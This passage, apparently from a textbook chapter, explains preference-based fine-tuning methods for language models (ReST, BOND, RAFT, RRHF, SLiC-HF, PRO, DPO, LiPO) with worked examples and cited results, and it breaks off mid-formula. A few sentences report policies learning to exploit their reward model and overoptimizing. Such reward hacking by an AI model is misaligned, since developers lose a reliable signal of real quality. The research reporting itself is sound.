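Some filters resemble RAFT but depend on the size of the scores. *Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling* (Gulcehre, Paine et al., 2023) alternates between two steps. The Grow step samples many responses from the current policy and adds them to the original training data. The Improve step discards everything that scores below a fixed threshold and fine-tunes the policy on the rest. Generating samples takes a lot of compute, so several Improve steps reuse the same samples with rising thresholds, drawn from the sequence 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 0.95 and 0.99 on a scale from 0 to 1. Each increase leaves fewer examples, so the learning rate falls with each step to limit overfitting.

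The effect of a threshold depends on the constant that the Bradley–Terry loss leaves undetermined. With a threshold of 2.5, the filter keeps A and B and discards C and D. If the reward model had given all four responses 1 point less, the filter would have kept nothing from this prompt. The same threshold keeps all four responses to the easy prompt from the earlier example, which score between 3.6 and 5.2.

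When scores are comparable across prompts, a threshold has an advantage because it can reject every response to a prompt, whereas RAFT always keeps one, even if all of them are bad. Gulcehre and colleagues applied ReST to machine translation and scored responses with Metric X, an existing model that rates a translation against the source text, without a reference translation. ReST relies on those scores being comparable across sentences.

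On a German-to-English dataset, ordinary supervised training reached an average score of 70.9 out of 100. Fine-tuning on all the generated translations without a filter raised it only to 71.9, but four Improve steps on the same translations raised it to 77.8. A second Grow step followed by three Improve steps raised it to 83.1. Most of the gain therefore came from filtering rather than from training on more of the model's own text. PPO reached only 71.6, possibly because it was poorly tuned for the task. All these scores come from the metric used for filtering, but human raters also preferred ReST's translations to those of the supervised model.

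Gulcehre and colleagues also tried more elaborate offline reinforcement learning losses in the Improve step. Plain imitation of the filtered responses worked best.

### Imitating best-of-n more exactly

Fine-tuning on the top-ranked responses aims to match best-of-$n$, but this is hard to achieve with a limited number of examples. Gui and colleagues sampled eight responses per prompt from Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, and fine-tuned it on the best ones in a single round. The result was only marginally better than the reference policy. RAFT's much larger gain came from many rounds, each with fresh samples from an improved policy.

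Their remedy, BoNBoN, also uses the worst of the $n$ responses. Best-of-$n$ multiplies a response's probability by $n u^{n-1}$, so it changes the log-probability of the best response relative to the worst by $(n-1)(\ln u_{\text{best}} - \ln u_{\text{worst}})$. On average this is

$$(n-1)\sum_{k=1}^{n-1}\frac{1}{k},$$

or 18.15 nats for $n = 8$. BoNBoN penalizes the squared difference between the policy's actual change and this number, which comes from $n$ alone and not from the scores. Used by itself, this penalty has a loophole. A policy can reach the right gap by making both responses less likely, as long as the worst one falls further, and the lost probability tended to go to very long responses. BoNBoN therefore adds the usual loss on the best response, which keeps its probability high.

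The combination did far better than either part alone on dialogue and summarization. DPO and a related pairwise method, IPO, could match its win rate only with much more drift, in some cases nearly doubling the average response length. The same reward model ranked the training responses and judged the results, so the experiment measures how well BoNBoN imitates best-of-$n$ but cannot detect overoptimization.

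*BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024) addresses a different weakness of fine-tuning on the winners. That loss minimizes the *forward* KL divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\text{best-of-}n} \,\|\, \pi)$, which averages over the winners and heavily penalizes a policy that gives any typical winner a low probability. A policy that cannot match the target exactly therefore spreads its probability widely, and may include responses that seldom win. The *backward* divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{best-of-}n})$, averages over the policy's own responses. It penalizes responses that best-of-$n$ would rarely return, but can leave the policy with too little variety. *Variational Best-of-N Alignment* uses only the backward divergence, while BOND uses a weighted average of the two.

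The backward KL term brings filtering close to ordinary RLHF. The RLHF optimum is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\, e^{r/\beta}$, and the best-of-$n$ distribution is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\, u^{n-1}$, where $u$ is the response's reward percentile under $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, written as a fraction. The two are the same if $r = \ln u$ and $\beta = 1/(n-1)$. Sampling more responses therefore changes the target in the same way as lowering the KL penalty, and $n = 8$ corresponds to $\beta = 1/7$. The logarithm also makes avoiding bad responses more important than finding excellent ones. Moving from the 10th percentile to the 50th adds 1.61 to the reward, but moving from the 50th to the 90th adds only 0.59.

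Sessa and colleagues conjecture that the objective is harder to exploit than a raw reward because it has this shape and does not depend on how the scores are scaled. Their experiments do not test this directly. On a summarization task with $n = 8$, the mixed objective came close to best-of-$n$ by both measures of divergence. Training on the winners alone gave clearly lower average log-quantiles.

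J-BOND, a version for larger models that takes less compute, repeatedly trains the policy to imitate best-of-2 sampling from a slowly moving copy of itself, called the anchor. For each prompt, it samples one response from the policy and two from the anchor. It fine-tunes the policy on the better of the anchor's two responses. The policy's own response receives a reward of $-\ln 16$ if it ranks below both, and 0 otherwise. A median response has a one-in-four chance of ranking below both, so its average reward is $-\tfrac{1}{4}\ln 16 = \ln 0.5$, exactly the logarithm of its quantile. Two comparisons give only a crude estimate of any one response's quantile, but more comparisons would require generating more text, which is the step that takes the most compute.

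On Gemma 7B, Google's open model, J-BOND achieved higher reward at a given KL divergence than a standard policy-gradient method did with any of four KL penalties. It also kept improving without a penalty chosen in advance. Developers therefore have one less setting to tune, but the target gives them no stopping point. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) describes the same trade-off, in which one round of distillation can at best match best-of-$n$ of the starting model and further gains require more rounds.

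A developer who plans to keep using best-of-$n$ after training may want a different training target. *Inference-Aware Fine-Tuning for Best-of-N Sampling in Large Language Models* (2024) trains a policy so that the best of its $n$ responses is good, even if a single response is not. On mathematics problems with Gemma 2B, fine-tuning on the best of 16 samples improved best-of-$n$ accuracy, but training directly for best-of-$n$ use improved it more. Fine-tuning on only the top-ranked responses can make the policy's responses less varied, and best-of-$n$ depends on that variety.

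### Filtering in released models

Beirami and colleagues note that Meta fine-tuned Llama 2 on best-of-$n$ responses in 2023. In 2024, Google DeepMind used J-BOND to train the 2-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 1.1, two sizes of RecurrentGemma, and the programming model CodeGemma 1.1. Sessa and colleagues report that the larger Gemma 1.1 did better than Mistral 7B v0.2 Instruct on safety and on following instructions. Those two models differ in much more than their final training stage, so the result shows that J-BOND works in a finished product but not how much it contributed.

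After the success of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025, many open projects turned to reasoning problems with checkable answers and adopted GRPO, the method used to train that model. *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* notes that they often did so without justification, and tests whether the simpler filter would have worked as well.

### When the order has only two levels

When a checker marks each response to a mathematics problem correct or incorrect, thresholds and ranks select the same responses, except when every response is wrong. *Beyond Human Data* (2023) adapts ReST to this case and interprets the method as expectation-maximization, a standard statistical procedure. One step weights the policy's samples by how likely they are to succeed, and the other fits the policy to the weighted samples. If both steps were exact, each round would raise a lower bound on the log-probability of success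 or leave it unchanged.

If the policy solves a problem with probability $p$, keeping only correct responses is top-fraction filtering with $a = p$, and the KL divergence of the filtered distribution from the policy is $\ln(1/p)$. That is 0.11 nats for a problem the policy solves 90 percent of the time and 2.30 nats for one it solves 10 percent of the time. Sampling more responses provides more examples and makes it less likely that a hard problem yields none, but it does not change the target distribution.

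When scores take only two values, their size doesn't affect GRPO either. If one of four responses is correct, its advantage is 1.73 and each of the others gets −0.58, whether the scores are 0 and 1 or −1 and 100. Comparing RAFT with GRPO on such problems therefore doesn't test whether the magnitude of scores is more useful than their order. The main difference is that GRPO makes incorrect responses less likely, while RAFT discards them.

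*A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* trained two models on a collection of about 860,000 mathematics problems, with four responses per problem, and averaged their accuracy over three benchmarks. RAFT++ corrects for outdated samples and also uses PPO's clipping.

| Method | Trains on failures | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 23.6% | 13.1% |
| RAFT | no | 52.3% | 25.9% |
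| RAFT++ | no | 56.1% | 27.6% |
| Reinforce | yes | 53.9% | 24.2% |
| PPO | yes | 52.5% | 26.9% |
| GRPO | yes | 56.3% | 28.4% |

RAFT++ scores 0.2 points below GRPO on the Qwen model and 0.8 below on the Llama model, and it beats PPO on both. Its two additions to RAFT, a correction and clipping, need to be used together. The correction without clipping did worse than plain RAFT, probably because a few very large corrections destabilized training.

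There is a mathematical reason to expect a small gap. Let $c$ be 1 for a correct response and 0 for an incorrect one. In their simplest forms, fine-tuning on correct responses follows the average of $c\,\nabla \log \pi$, and Reinforce with scores of 1 and −1 follows the average of $(2c-1)\,\nabla \log \pi$. Averaged over all of a policy's own responses, $\nabla \log \pi$ is zero, so

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(2c-1)\,\nabla \log \pi\big] = 2\,\mathbb{E}\big[c\,\nabla \log \pi\big].$$

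With unlimited fresh samples, training would push the policy in the same direction whether it penalized failures or ignored them. The differences come from small samples, several training steps on the same responses, and clipping.

RAFT++ improved faster than GRPO at first, but it slowed markedly around the hundredth iteration and GRPO overtook it. The paper attributes the slowdown to a rapid fall in entropy, a measure of how evenly the policy spreads its probability over possible continuations. A policy that trains only on its own successes keeps reinforcing the solutions it already finds, and eventually its samples contain few new ones. Raising the upper clipping limit from 0.2 to 0.28 lets unlikely tokens gain probability faster. On the Llama model, this kept entropy higher and recovered part of the lost performance late in training, without using failures.

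Failed responses seem to help mainly when the same prompt also has a successful one to compare them with. When every response to a problem is wrong, Reinforce lowers the probability of all of them and has no correct response to raise. GRPO gives each of them an advantage of zero, so it effectively skips the problem. Removing such problems from Reinforce's training data produced the largest improvement of any change tested on the Llama model, whereas dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards, as GRPO does, added almost nothing. A version of Reinforce that skips problems with all-correct or all-wrong responses reached 56.4 percent on Qwen and 28.5 percent on Llama, level with GRPO.

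## Training with a ranking loss over several responses

A ranking loss trains the policy on the whole list of responses, whereas fine-tuning on the top-ranked response discards the rest. The loss compares the reward model's ranking of the responses with their ranking by likelihood under the policy, and penalizes the policy where the two disagree. Published losses differ in how they measure likelihood and how they treat pairs that are already in the right order. Some also use the size of the reward model's scores as a weight.

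### The RRHF loss

For each response $y_i$, RRHF computes the average log-probability per token,

$$p_i = \frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_t \log \pi(y_{i,t} \mid x, y_{i,<t}),$$

which is the last column of the table for responses A to D. Its ranking loss adds up the violations over all pairs:

$$L_{\text{rank}} = \sum_{r_i < r_j} \max(0,\; p_i - p_j).$$

A should be the most likely of the four, but its $p$ is −1.2, lower than B's −0.9 and C's −1.0. The pair A and B therefore adds 0.3 to the loss, and A and C adds 0.2. The other four pairs are in the right order and add nothing, so the loss is 0.5. The scores only determine which response in each pair should be more likely. If D's score were 0.3 instead of −7.0, D would still rank last and the loss would still be 0.5.

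A gradient step raises $p_A$ with a strength of 2, because the policy wrongly ranks A below both B and C, and lowers $p_B$ and $p_C$ with a strength of 1 each. It lowers B even though the reward model scores B almost as high as A, but does nothing to D, the worst response, because the policy already ranks D last.

Each term of the loss is zero once its pair is in the correct order. If training raises $p_A$ to −0.89, the ranking loss and its gradient are both zero, even though A leads B by only 0.01 per token. Yuan and colleagues modelled their loss on an earlier one for summarization, which required a lead that grew with the difference in rank. They dropped this margin because RRHF worked well without it and tuning it took time.

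The second part of RRHF is ordinary fine-tuning on the top-ranked response:

$$L_{\text{ft}} = -\sum_t \log \pi(y_{\text{best},t} \mid x, y_{\text{best},<t}), \qquad L = L_{\text{rank}} + L_{\text{ft}}.$$

The fine-tuning loss is much larger than the ranking loss. If A is 50 tokens long, $L_{\text{ft}}$ is 60, while the ranking loss is 0.5. Even averaged per token, $L_{\text{ft}}$ would be 1.2. Yuan and colleagues tried multiplying the ranking loss by 10 and by 100, and both gave worse results. RRHF is therefore closer to fine-tuning on the best response, with the ranking loss as a correction, than to a pure ranking method.

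Without the division by length in $p_i$, almost all the training signal would favour longer responses. A pair would nearly always count as a violation when the better response is longer, and as correct when it is shorter. For example, if A is 100 tokens long and C is 20, their total log-probabilities are −120 and −20, so this one pair would contribute 100 to the loss instead of 0.2.

### RRHF against PPO and against plain fine-tuning

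Starting from Alpaca, RRHF and PPO both reached an average reward of −1.03 on the Helpful and Harmless dataset. With the same sampling method as the PPO runs, RRHF reached −0.96. Human judges saw almost no difference between the RRHF model that scored −1.03 and PPO, with 27 wins for RRHF, 48 ties and 25 losses.

However, the two methods learned from different data. RRHF's lists included the dataset's own two responses to each prompt, whereas PPO trains only on what its policy generates. This probably explains RRHF's largest lead, which was on LLaMA, where it scored −1.34 and PPO scored −1.62. In the earlier table of sampling sources, RRHF did just as well on LLaMA when it used only the dataset's responses. On Alpaca, when RRHF was trained without those responses, it scored slightly below PPO.

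Removing the ranking term leaves plain fine-tuning on the best response. With ordinary beam search, this lowered the reward from −1.03 to −1.14. Alpaca scored −1.18 before this training, so the ranking term accounted for 0.11 of the 0.15 total improvement, a gain measured only in proxy reward.

A separate test shows that the policy learns the order. Yuan and colleagues used $p_i$ as a score and counted how often the human-preferred response in a pair scored higher. The rate was 45.13 percent for Alpaca, which is worse than guessing, and 46.03 percent after PPO training. After RRHF it was 61.75 percent, compared with 68.49 percent for the reward model that supplied the rankings.

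All these runs used responses collected before training. When the policy instead generated new responses as it trained, without a KL penalty, it learned to exploit the reward model.

### SLiC-HF and the margin

Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *SLiC-HF*, use a similar loss with a margin. For a better response $y^+$ and a worse one $y^-$, it is

$$L = \max\big(0,\; \delta - \log \pi(y^+ \mid x) + \log \pi(y^- \mid x)\big) - \lambda \log \pi(y_{\text{ref}} \mid x),$$

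with $\delta = 1$. The pair stops contributing only when the better response leads by a full nat. The last term is fine-tuning on a target response, either a human-written one or the best of the samples, and the choice made little difference. The loss uses total log-probabilities, not averages. If A to D are all 50 tokens long, their totals are −60, −45, −50 and −75. The pair A and B then contributes 16 and the pair A and C contributes 11, while every other pair already has a lead of more than 1 and contributes nothing.

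The loss depends only on which response is better, so it does not require a reward model. Zhao and colleagues also trained a ranking model, which compares two summaries and predicts which is better. It agreed with human raters on 73.23 percent of validation pairs, compared with 71.34 percent for a reward model that scored each summary separately. To apply it to more than two responses, they ran a knockout tournament, which takes $m-1$ comparisons for $m$ responses and produces $m-1$ training pairs. PPO cannot use a ranking model directly because it requires a score for each response, so order-based training has an advantage here even if reward-model scores are not distorted.

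The experiments used Reddit posts and summaries. A language model with 770 million parameters generated eight summaries per post. The evaluation also used the ranking model, measuring the share of generated summaries it ranked above the human-written ones.

| Training | Win rate against human-written summaries | Average length in words |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 44.96% | 23.57 |
| Fine-tuning on the best of 8 | 65.43% | 28.26 |
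| SLiC-HF, best of 8 as the target | 85.51% | 37.50 |
| SLiC-HF, human-written target | 86.21% | 37.96 |
| SLiC-HF, human-written target, 64 summaries | 86.41% | 40.53 |

The second and third rows compare a filter with a ranking loss on samples from the same model. Human raters also preferred SLiC-HF, the model trained with the ranking loss. They chose the best of four summaries, one from each of these two models, one from the starting model and one written by a human. They picked SLiC-HF's 73 percent of the time and the filtered model's 5 percent. SLiC-HF also did better when Zhao and colleagues compared summaries of similar length. However, the filtered model had only one round of training, and RAFT gains much of its reward over repeated rounds. Increasing the number of summaries from 8 to 64 barely helped.

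Human raters preferred SLiC-HF to a 6-billion-parameter PPO model from earlier work by 66% to 34% when the ranking model had labelled SLiC-HF's training pairs. When the reward model had labelled them, the split was 56% to 44%, which was not statistically significant. SLiC-HF's summaries were longer than PPO's in both cases, and the two methods were about equal at similar lengths. Like RAFT, SLiC-HF needs only one model in memory during training.

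### PRO and the Plackett–Luce model

RRHF and SLiC-HF break a ranking into pairs. Song, Yu and colleagues keep it whole in *Preference Ranking Optimization for Human Alignment* (2023), which introduced the method PRO. Their loss has the form of the Plackett–Luce model, an extension of Bradley–Terry from pairs to lists. Under this model, someone picks a winner from the whole list, removes it, picks a winner from the rest, and continues until one response is left. Each pick has a probability proportional to the exponential of the response's strength. PRO uses the same length-normalized $p_i$ as RRHF for the strength. With the responses numbered from best to worst, the loss is

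$$L_{\text{PL}} = -\sum_{k=1}^{n-1} \log \frac{\exp(p_k)}{\sum_{i=k}^{n} \exp(p_i)}.$$

For A to D, the three terms are 1.46 for picking A from all four, 0.90 for picking B from the remaining three, and 0.47 for picking C over D. They add up to 2.83, so the reward model's order has a probability of 5.9 percent under the policy's likelihoods. If all 24 possible orders were equally likely, that probability would be 4.2 percent. With two responses, the loss reduces to a Bradley–Terry comparison. The loss is smooth, so training keeps widening the gaps between the responses' likelihoods after the order is right.

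This version uses only the order of the rewards. The default version of PRO also scales the strengths by differences in reward, because Song and colleagues wanted to penalize a slightly worse response less than a much worse one. In the term for response $k$, they multiply each worse response's $p_i$ by $r_k - r_i$, and $p_k$ by the largest of these differences, $r_k - r_n$. The loss for A to D becomes 18.45. If D's score were 0.3 instead of −7.0, the loss would be 4.70.

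The scaling has a side effect that is easiest to see in the gradients. The next table shows how strongly one step raises (+) or lowers (−) each response's $p$.

| Loss | A | B | C | D | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RRHF, ranking term only | +2 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| PRO, order only | +0.77 | +0.28 | −0.27 | −0.77 | 0 |
| PRO, scaled by score differences | +10.10 | +9.70 | −2.52 | −0.18 | +17.10 |

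The purely ordinal losses only move likelihood from some responses to others, so their rows sum to zero. The scaled loss multiplies the log-probabilities by different amounts, rather than the gaps between them, so it mostly raises the likelihood of the best responses, much as fine-tuning on them would, and hardly lowers that of D.

PRO also includes a fine-tuning term on the best response. Song and colleagues trained LLaMA-7B on the Helpful and Harmless dataset, using either the dataset's two responses per prompt or those two plus a third from Alpaca or ChatGPT. One reward model ranked the lists of three, and a different one scored the trained models' responses, with scores reported here on a scale from 0 to 100.

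| Method | Dataset's two | Plus one from Alpaca | Plus one from ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the best | 48.83 | 57.66 | 63.83 |
| RRHF | 52.25 | 55.39 | 63.12 |
| DPO | 52.75 | 59.27 | 64.10 |
| PRO | 55.35 | 58.72 | 67.97 |
| PRO without score differences | 55.04 | 58.40 | 68.40 |
| PRO without score differences or fine-tuning | 46.17 | 32.33 | 43.16 |

As long as the fine-tuning term was present, the size of the scores hardly mattered. Leaving out the score differences lowered the reward by about 0.3 points in two cases and raised it by 0.4 in the third. The order of the responses below the best one hardly mattered either. When Song and colleagues kept only the first term, which compares the best response with all the rest, the reward fell by 0.6 points with Alpaca's responses and 0.2 with ChatGPT's.

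Song and colleagues also extended the lists to four and five responses. Longer lists generally gave better results, but the benefit depended on where the added responses came from. More than one extra response from Alpaca added little, while each additional response from ChatGPT helped. Variety also helped: adding one response from Alpaca and one from the weaker model Curie worked better than adding two from Alpaca. These gains are not purely an effect of length, because a ChatGPT response often becomes the new best response in the list, and the researchers also raised the weight of the fine-tuning term with length, from 0.05 for two responses to 0.8 for five.

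Human evaluation was less favourable to PRO than the reward scores were. Three annotators compared responses from PRO, trained on the dataset's two responses per prompt, with the dataset's preferred responses. They preferred PRO's in 22.5 percent of cases and the dataset's in 21.25 percent, and called the rest ties.

### DPO on pairs labelled by a reward model

DPO measures likelihood relative to the reference policy. Its starting point is the RLHF optimum, $\pi \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}$. Solving this for the reward gives

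$$r(x,y) = s(x,y) + \beta \log Z(x), \qquad s(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)},$$

where $Z(x)$ is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Researchers call $s$ the implicit reward. In a comparison between two responses to the same prompt, $Z(x)$ cancels, and the Bradley–Terry loss becomes

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(s(x,y^+) - s(x,y^-)\big).$$

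DPO was designed for human comparisons, but a developer can also sample several responses and use a reward model's scores to label the better response in a pair as $y^+$. Training then uses only the order of the scores if the developer also chooses the pairs by rank, for example by pairing the best response with the worst.

Before training, the policy equals the reference policy, so every $s$ is zero and every pair has a loss of $\ln 2$, or 0.69. DPO therefore pushes A above D just as hard as it pushes A above B, while A and D add nothing to RRHF's loss because they are already in order. DPO can also reach a low loss without correcting the policy's order. If A and B are 50 tokens long, B's log-probability starts 15 nats above A's. With $\beta = 0.1$, raising A by 10 nats relative to B lowers the loss to 0.31, but B's log-probability is still 5 nats higher.

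Labelling by order also changes what DPO converges to. The reward model gives A a 55 percent chance of beating B. If a developer drew many random labels with that probability, the average loss would be lowest at $s_A - s_B = 0.2$, which equals the reward model's score gap. If the label is always "A is better", the loss keeps falling as $s_A - s_B$ grows, so it has no minimum. $\beta$ then no longer limits how far the policy should move for this pair. This may be one reason DPO overoptimizes even though its loss contains the reference policy.

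### LiPO and the value of the labels

A similar, long-standing problem in search is ordering documents so that the best ones for a query come first. Liu, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *LiPO*, apply the losses used for search ranking to language models, treating prompts as queries and responses as documents. In search ranking, DPO applied to all pairs in a list is known as the pairwise logistic loss, a version of SLiC as the pairwise hinge loss, and the Plackett–Luce loss with DPO's $s$ in place of $p$ as "list-MLE".

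Liu and colleagues object that purely ordinal losses discard useful information. Such losses treat quality labels of 0.99, 0.50 and 0.01 the same as 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49. Their own loss, LiPO-λ, is DPO over all pairs with a weight on each:

$$L = \sum_{\psi_i > \psi_j} \Delta_{ij}\,\log\big(1+e^{-(s_i - s_j)}\big), \qquad \Delta_{ij} = \big|2^{\psi_i} - 2^{\psi_j}\big|\cdot\left|\frac{1}{\log(1+\tau_i)} - \frac{1}{\log(1+\tau_j)}\right|.$$

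Here $\psi_i$ is the label of response $i$ and $\tau_i$ is its current rank by $s$. The first factor gives more weight to pairs that differ greatly in quality, and the second to pairs in which one response is near the top of the policy's ranking.

In the main experiments, $\psi_i$ is the average probability that response $i$ beats each response in its list, with its probability of beating itself set to one half. For A to D, the Bradley–Terry probabilities give labels of 0.75, 0.72, 0.41 and 0.13. If the policy currently ranks them B, C, A, D, the pair B and D has a weight of 0.46, while the near-tie between A and B has a weight of only 0.02. LiPO-λ therefore depends on the magnitudes of the scores, but only to a limited extent. Changing D's score from −7.0 to −700 would hardly affect any weight, because C already beats D 99.9 percent of the time. Changing it to 0.3 would make the first factor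 for C and D about 18 times smaller.

Liu and colleagues trained a model with 770 million parameters on eight responses per prompt. The table gives win rates against the dataset's target responses, according to the ranking model that labelled the training data and according to PaLM 2, a separate language model.

| Loss | What it uses | Summaries: ranking model | Summaries: PaLM 2 | Dialogue: ranking model | Dialogue: PaLM 2 |
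|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error per response | values | 49.43 | 39.94 | 57.55 | 21.97 |
| Pairwise hinge | order | 87.23 | 67.16 | 89.68 | 42.07 |
| DPO, all pairs | order | 88.52 | 67.09 | 91.11 | 44.80 |
| List-MLE | order | 88.27 | 67.13 | 90.61 | 43.25 |
| LiPO-λ | order and values | 90.60 | 68.26 | 92.60 | 47.90 |

LiPO-λ has the highest win rate in every column. With PaLM 2 as the judge, its lead over DPO is within the margin of error on summaries, but on dialogue it is about 3 points, which exceeds that margin. Human raters chose LiPO-λ's summary as the best of three 40 percent of the time, compared with 19 percent for DPO's and 16 percent for list-MLE's. On dialogue, they chose LiPO-λ's response 27 percent of the time, and DPO's and list-MLE's 20 percent each.

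The squared-error loss sets an impossible target, so its poor result does not show that values are useless without order. The loss trains each $s_i$ to equal a label, and the labels average 0.5. The responses came from the reference policy, and the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over that policy's responses is minus a KL divergence, so it can never be above zero.

A version of LiPO-λ in which the first factor is the same for every pair is a better test of the labels' value. It uses only the order of the labels, and it did worse than the full loss on both datasets. This conflicts with PRO's results, where score differences added almost nothing. The results may differ because LiPO-λ uses win probabilities, which are bounded and give near-ties little weight, whereas PRO multiplies by raw differences, which can be arbitrarily large.

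LiPO-λ becomes purely ordinal when only ranks are available, because its labels then follow from the ranks. Liu and colleagues tried this on conversations for which people had ranked three responses. LiPO-λ won 27.10 percent of comparisons, DPO 25.48 percent and list-MLE 23.54 percent. The test set had only 155 prompts, so the lead over DPO is two or three prompts.

| Method | How it measures likelihood | Fine-tuning term | Purely ordinal |
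|---|---|---|---|
| RRHF | average per token | yes | yes |
| SLiC-HF | total | yes | yes |
| PRO without score differences | average per token | yes | yes |
| PRO, default | average per token | yes | no, scales by score differences |
| DPO | change from reference policy | no | yes, if pairs are chosen by rank |
| List-MLE | change from reference policy | no | yes |
| LiPO-λ | change from reference policy | no | no, except with labels made from ranks |

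Liu and colleagues list PRO as equivalent to list-MLE and say that it ignores label values. PRO ignores label values only in the version without score differences, and even that version differs from list-MLE in how it measures likelihood and in having a fine-tuning term. Another listwise method, LIRE, multiplies rewards into its loss and is not ordinal in any version.

### Whether lists beat pairs

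Once the policy has computed the likelihood of each response in a list, comparing every pair takes only a little arithmetic. Applying DPO to all pairs therefore takes practically the same compute as applying a listwise loss to the same responses. The two are also about equally good if both use only the order of the responses. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, list-MLE was slightly behind DPO on most measures.

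In *Ordinal Preference Optimization*, Zhao, Wang and Yin (2024) found a small difference in the other direction. They trained Mistral-7B on eight responses per prompt, then averaged its win rates against the starting model across two reward models and two benchmarks judged by GPT-4 Turbo.

| Loss | Average win rate |
|---|---|
| DPO, best against worst only | 67.38 |
| DPO, all pairs | 78.25 |
| DPO, best against each of the others | 79.23 |
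| Pairwise hinge | 79.28 |
| List-MLE | 79.35 |
| DPO with LiPO-λ's weights | 80.71 |
| OPO | 80.85 |

OPO (ordinal preference optimization), the paper's own method, optimizes a smooth approximation of a standard measure of search-ranking quality. Despite its name, OPO is not purely ordinal, because the measure depends on the label values as well as their order.

Training on a single pair does much worse than the other options. Comparing the best response with each of the others does as well as comparing all pairs, which agrees with PRO's finding that the first term of its loss accounts for most of the improvement. On the much smaller Qwen2-0.5B, training on all pairs scored only 1.6 points higher than training on a single pair on the same four measures.

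The single-pair method also takes less compute, since the policy trains on two responses instead of eight. These studies lengthen the lists for a fixed set of prompts, so longer lists always mean more training text. They don't show whether a developer who can collect 8,000 responses should get eight for each of 1,000 prompts or two for each of 4,000. Liu and colleagues found that most losses work better with lists of more than two responses, but only LiPO-λ improved reliably as list length increased to eight.

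Work since 2025 has mostly changed the form of the rankings used for training. Tang and Feng (2025), in *Beyond Pairwise*, train on partial rankings, such as the best response alone or the top few in order. They compare a model based on numerical utilities with one based on ranks alone, and report better results than existing methods on three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. *Beyond Pairs* (2026) criticizes PRO and LiPO for assuming a strict order and replaces the list with a graph of preferences, which can leave two equally good responses unordered. It reports higher accuracy than pairwise and listwise methods on mathematics and programming problems.

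*Listwise Direct Preference Optimization with Multi-Dimensional Preference Mixing* (2025) trains the policy toward a target distribution over the whole list of responses. Llama 3.2 1B trained this way averaged 46.23 percent on six benchmarks, compared with 43.69 percent when trained with DPO. Those benchmarks mostly test knowledge and reasoning, so the result is weak evidence about how well the method learns preferences. *Follow the Winners* (2026) derives a Plackett–Luce objective from a general theory of reinforcement learning instead of choosing it as a loss. With two responses, the objective reduces to DPO.

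*Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* (2026) adds a correction for the possibility that the ranking is wrong. The correction is based on the ranking of the same list that would give the highest Plackett–Luce loss. This worst-case ranking is always the reverse of the policy's own order, so no search is needed. With the likelihoods of A to D, it is D, A, C, B, which gives a loss of 3.78 instead of 2.83.

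### When good responses become less likely

A policy can satisfy a ranking loss, like BoNBoN's penalty, while making every response in the list less likely. Suppose training changes the average log-probabilities of A to D from −1.2, −0.9, −1.0 and −1.5 to −2.0, −2.5, −2.6 and −3.0. RRHF's ranking loss falls from 0.5 to zero, even though all four responses, including A, become less likely. The lost probability goes to responses outside the list, which the reward model did not rank.

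Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this *likelihood displacement*. It is harmless if the responses that gain probability are as good as the preferred one, but they may be worse. The researchers trained small models with DPO on a single prompt with one-word answers. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words that gained the most probability.

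This happens because similar responses share most of their internal representation. A language model computes a hidden vector from the text so far and scores each possible next token by how well the token's own vector aligns with it. Training on a pair moves the hidden vector in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected one's. For example, suppose the token vectors lie on a single axis, with "Yes" at +1, "No" at −1 and "Never" at −2. If "No" is preferred to "Never", the difference is +1, so training moves the hidden vector toward "Yes". This raises the score of "No" relative to "Never", but it also raises the score of "Yes" relative to both.

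The same thing can happen with full responses. Razin and colleagues tried to make two models refuse unsafe requests more often, using pairs of each model's own responses. In over 70 percent of the pairs, both responses were refusals, so DPO mostly trained the models to prefer one refusal to another. This lowered the refusal rate on the training prompts from 74.4 to 33.4 percent for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5 to 54.8 percent for Gemma-2B-IT. *DPO-Shift* (2025) also finds that DPO lowers the likelihood of both preferred and rejected responses on test data, so the effect is not limited to the training pairs.

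As in BoNBoN, the fine-tuning term counters this because it depends on the best response's own likelihood. In the example with A to D, RRHF's total loss before the change is 0.5 plus 1.2, or 1.7, if both terms are averages per token. After the change it is 0 plus 2.0, so making all four responses less likely increases the loss. Raising $p_A$ to −0.89 instead reduces the total to 0.89. But the fine-tuning term only discourages lowering the likelihood of the best response, so RRHF can still make a good runner-up such as B less likely.

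PRO's results fit this explanation, although Song and colleagues did not measure likelihoods. They measured reward and BLEU, the overlap between the policy's responses and reference text. On the lists with Alpaca's responses, removing both the fine-tuning term and the score differences cut BLEU from 22.11 to 2.05, which suggests that the policy had stopped writing normal answers. Removing only the fine-tuning term cut it to 18.29. As the table of gradients shows, scaling by score differences raises the likelihood of the best responses overall, so it can partly replace fine-tuning. With only two responses, the scaling multiplies both log-probabilities by the same number and has no such effect. In that case, removing only the fine-tuning term cut BLEU from 21.54 to 9.85.

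Razin and colleagues found that choosing better pairs works better than adding a fine-tuning term. They measure the similarity of two responses as

$$\text{CHES} = \langle H^+, H^- \rangle - \lVert H^+ \rVert^2,$$

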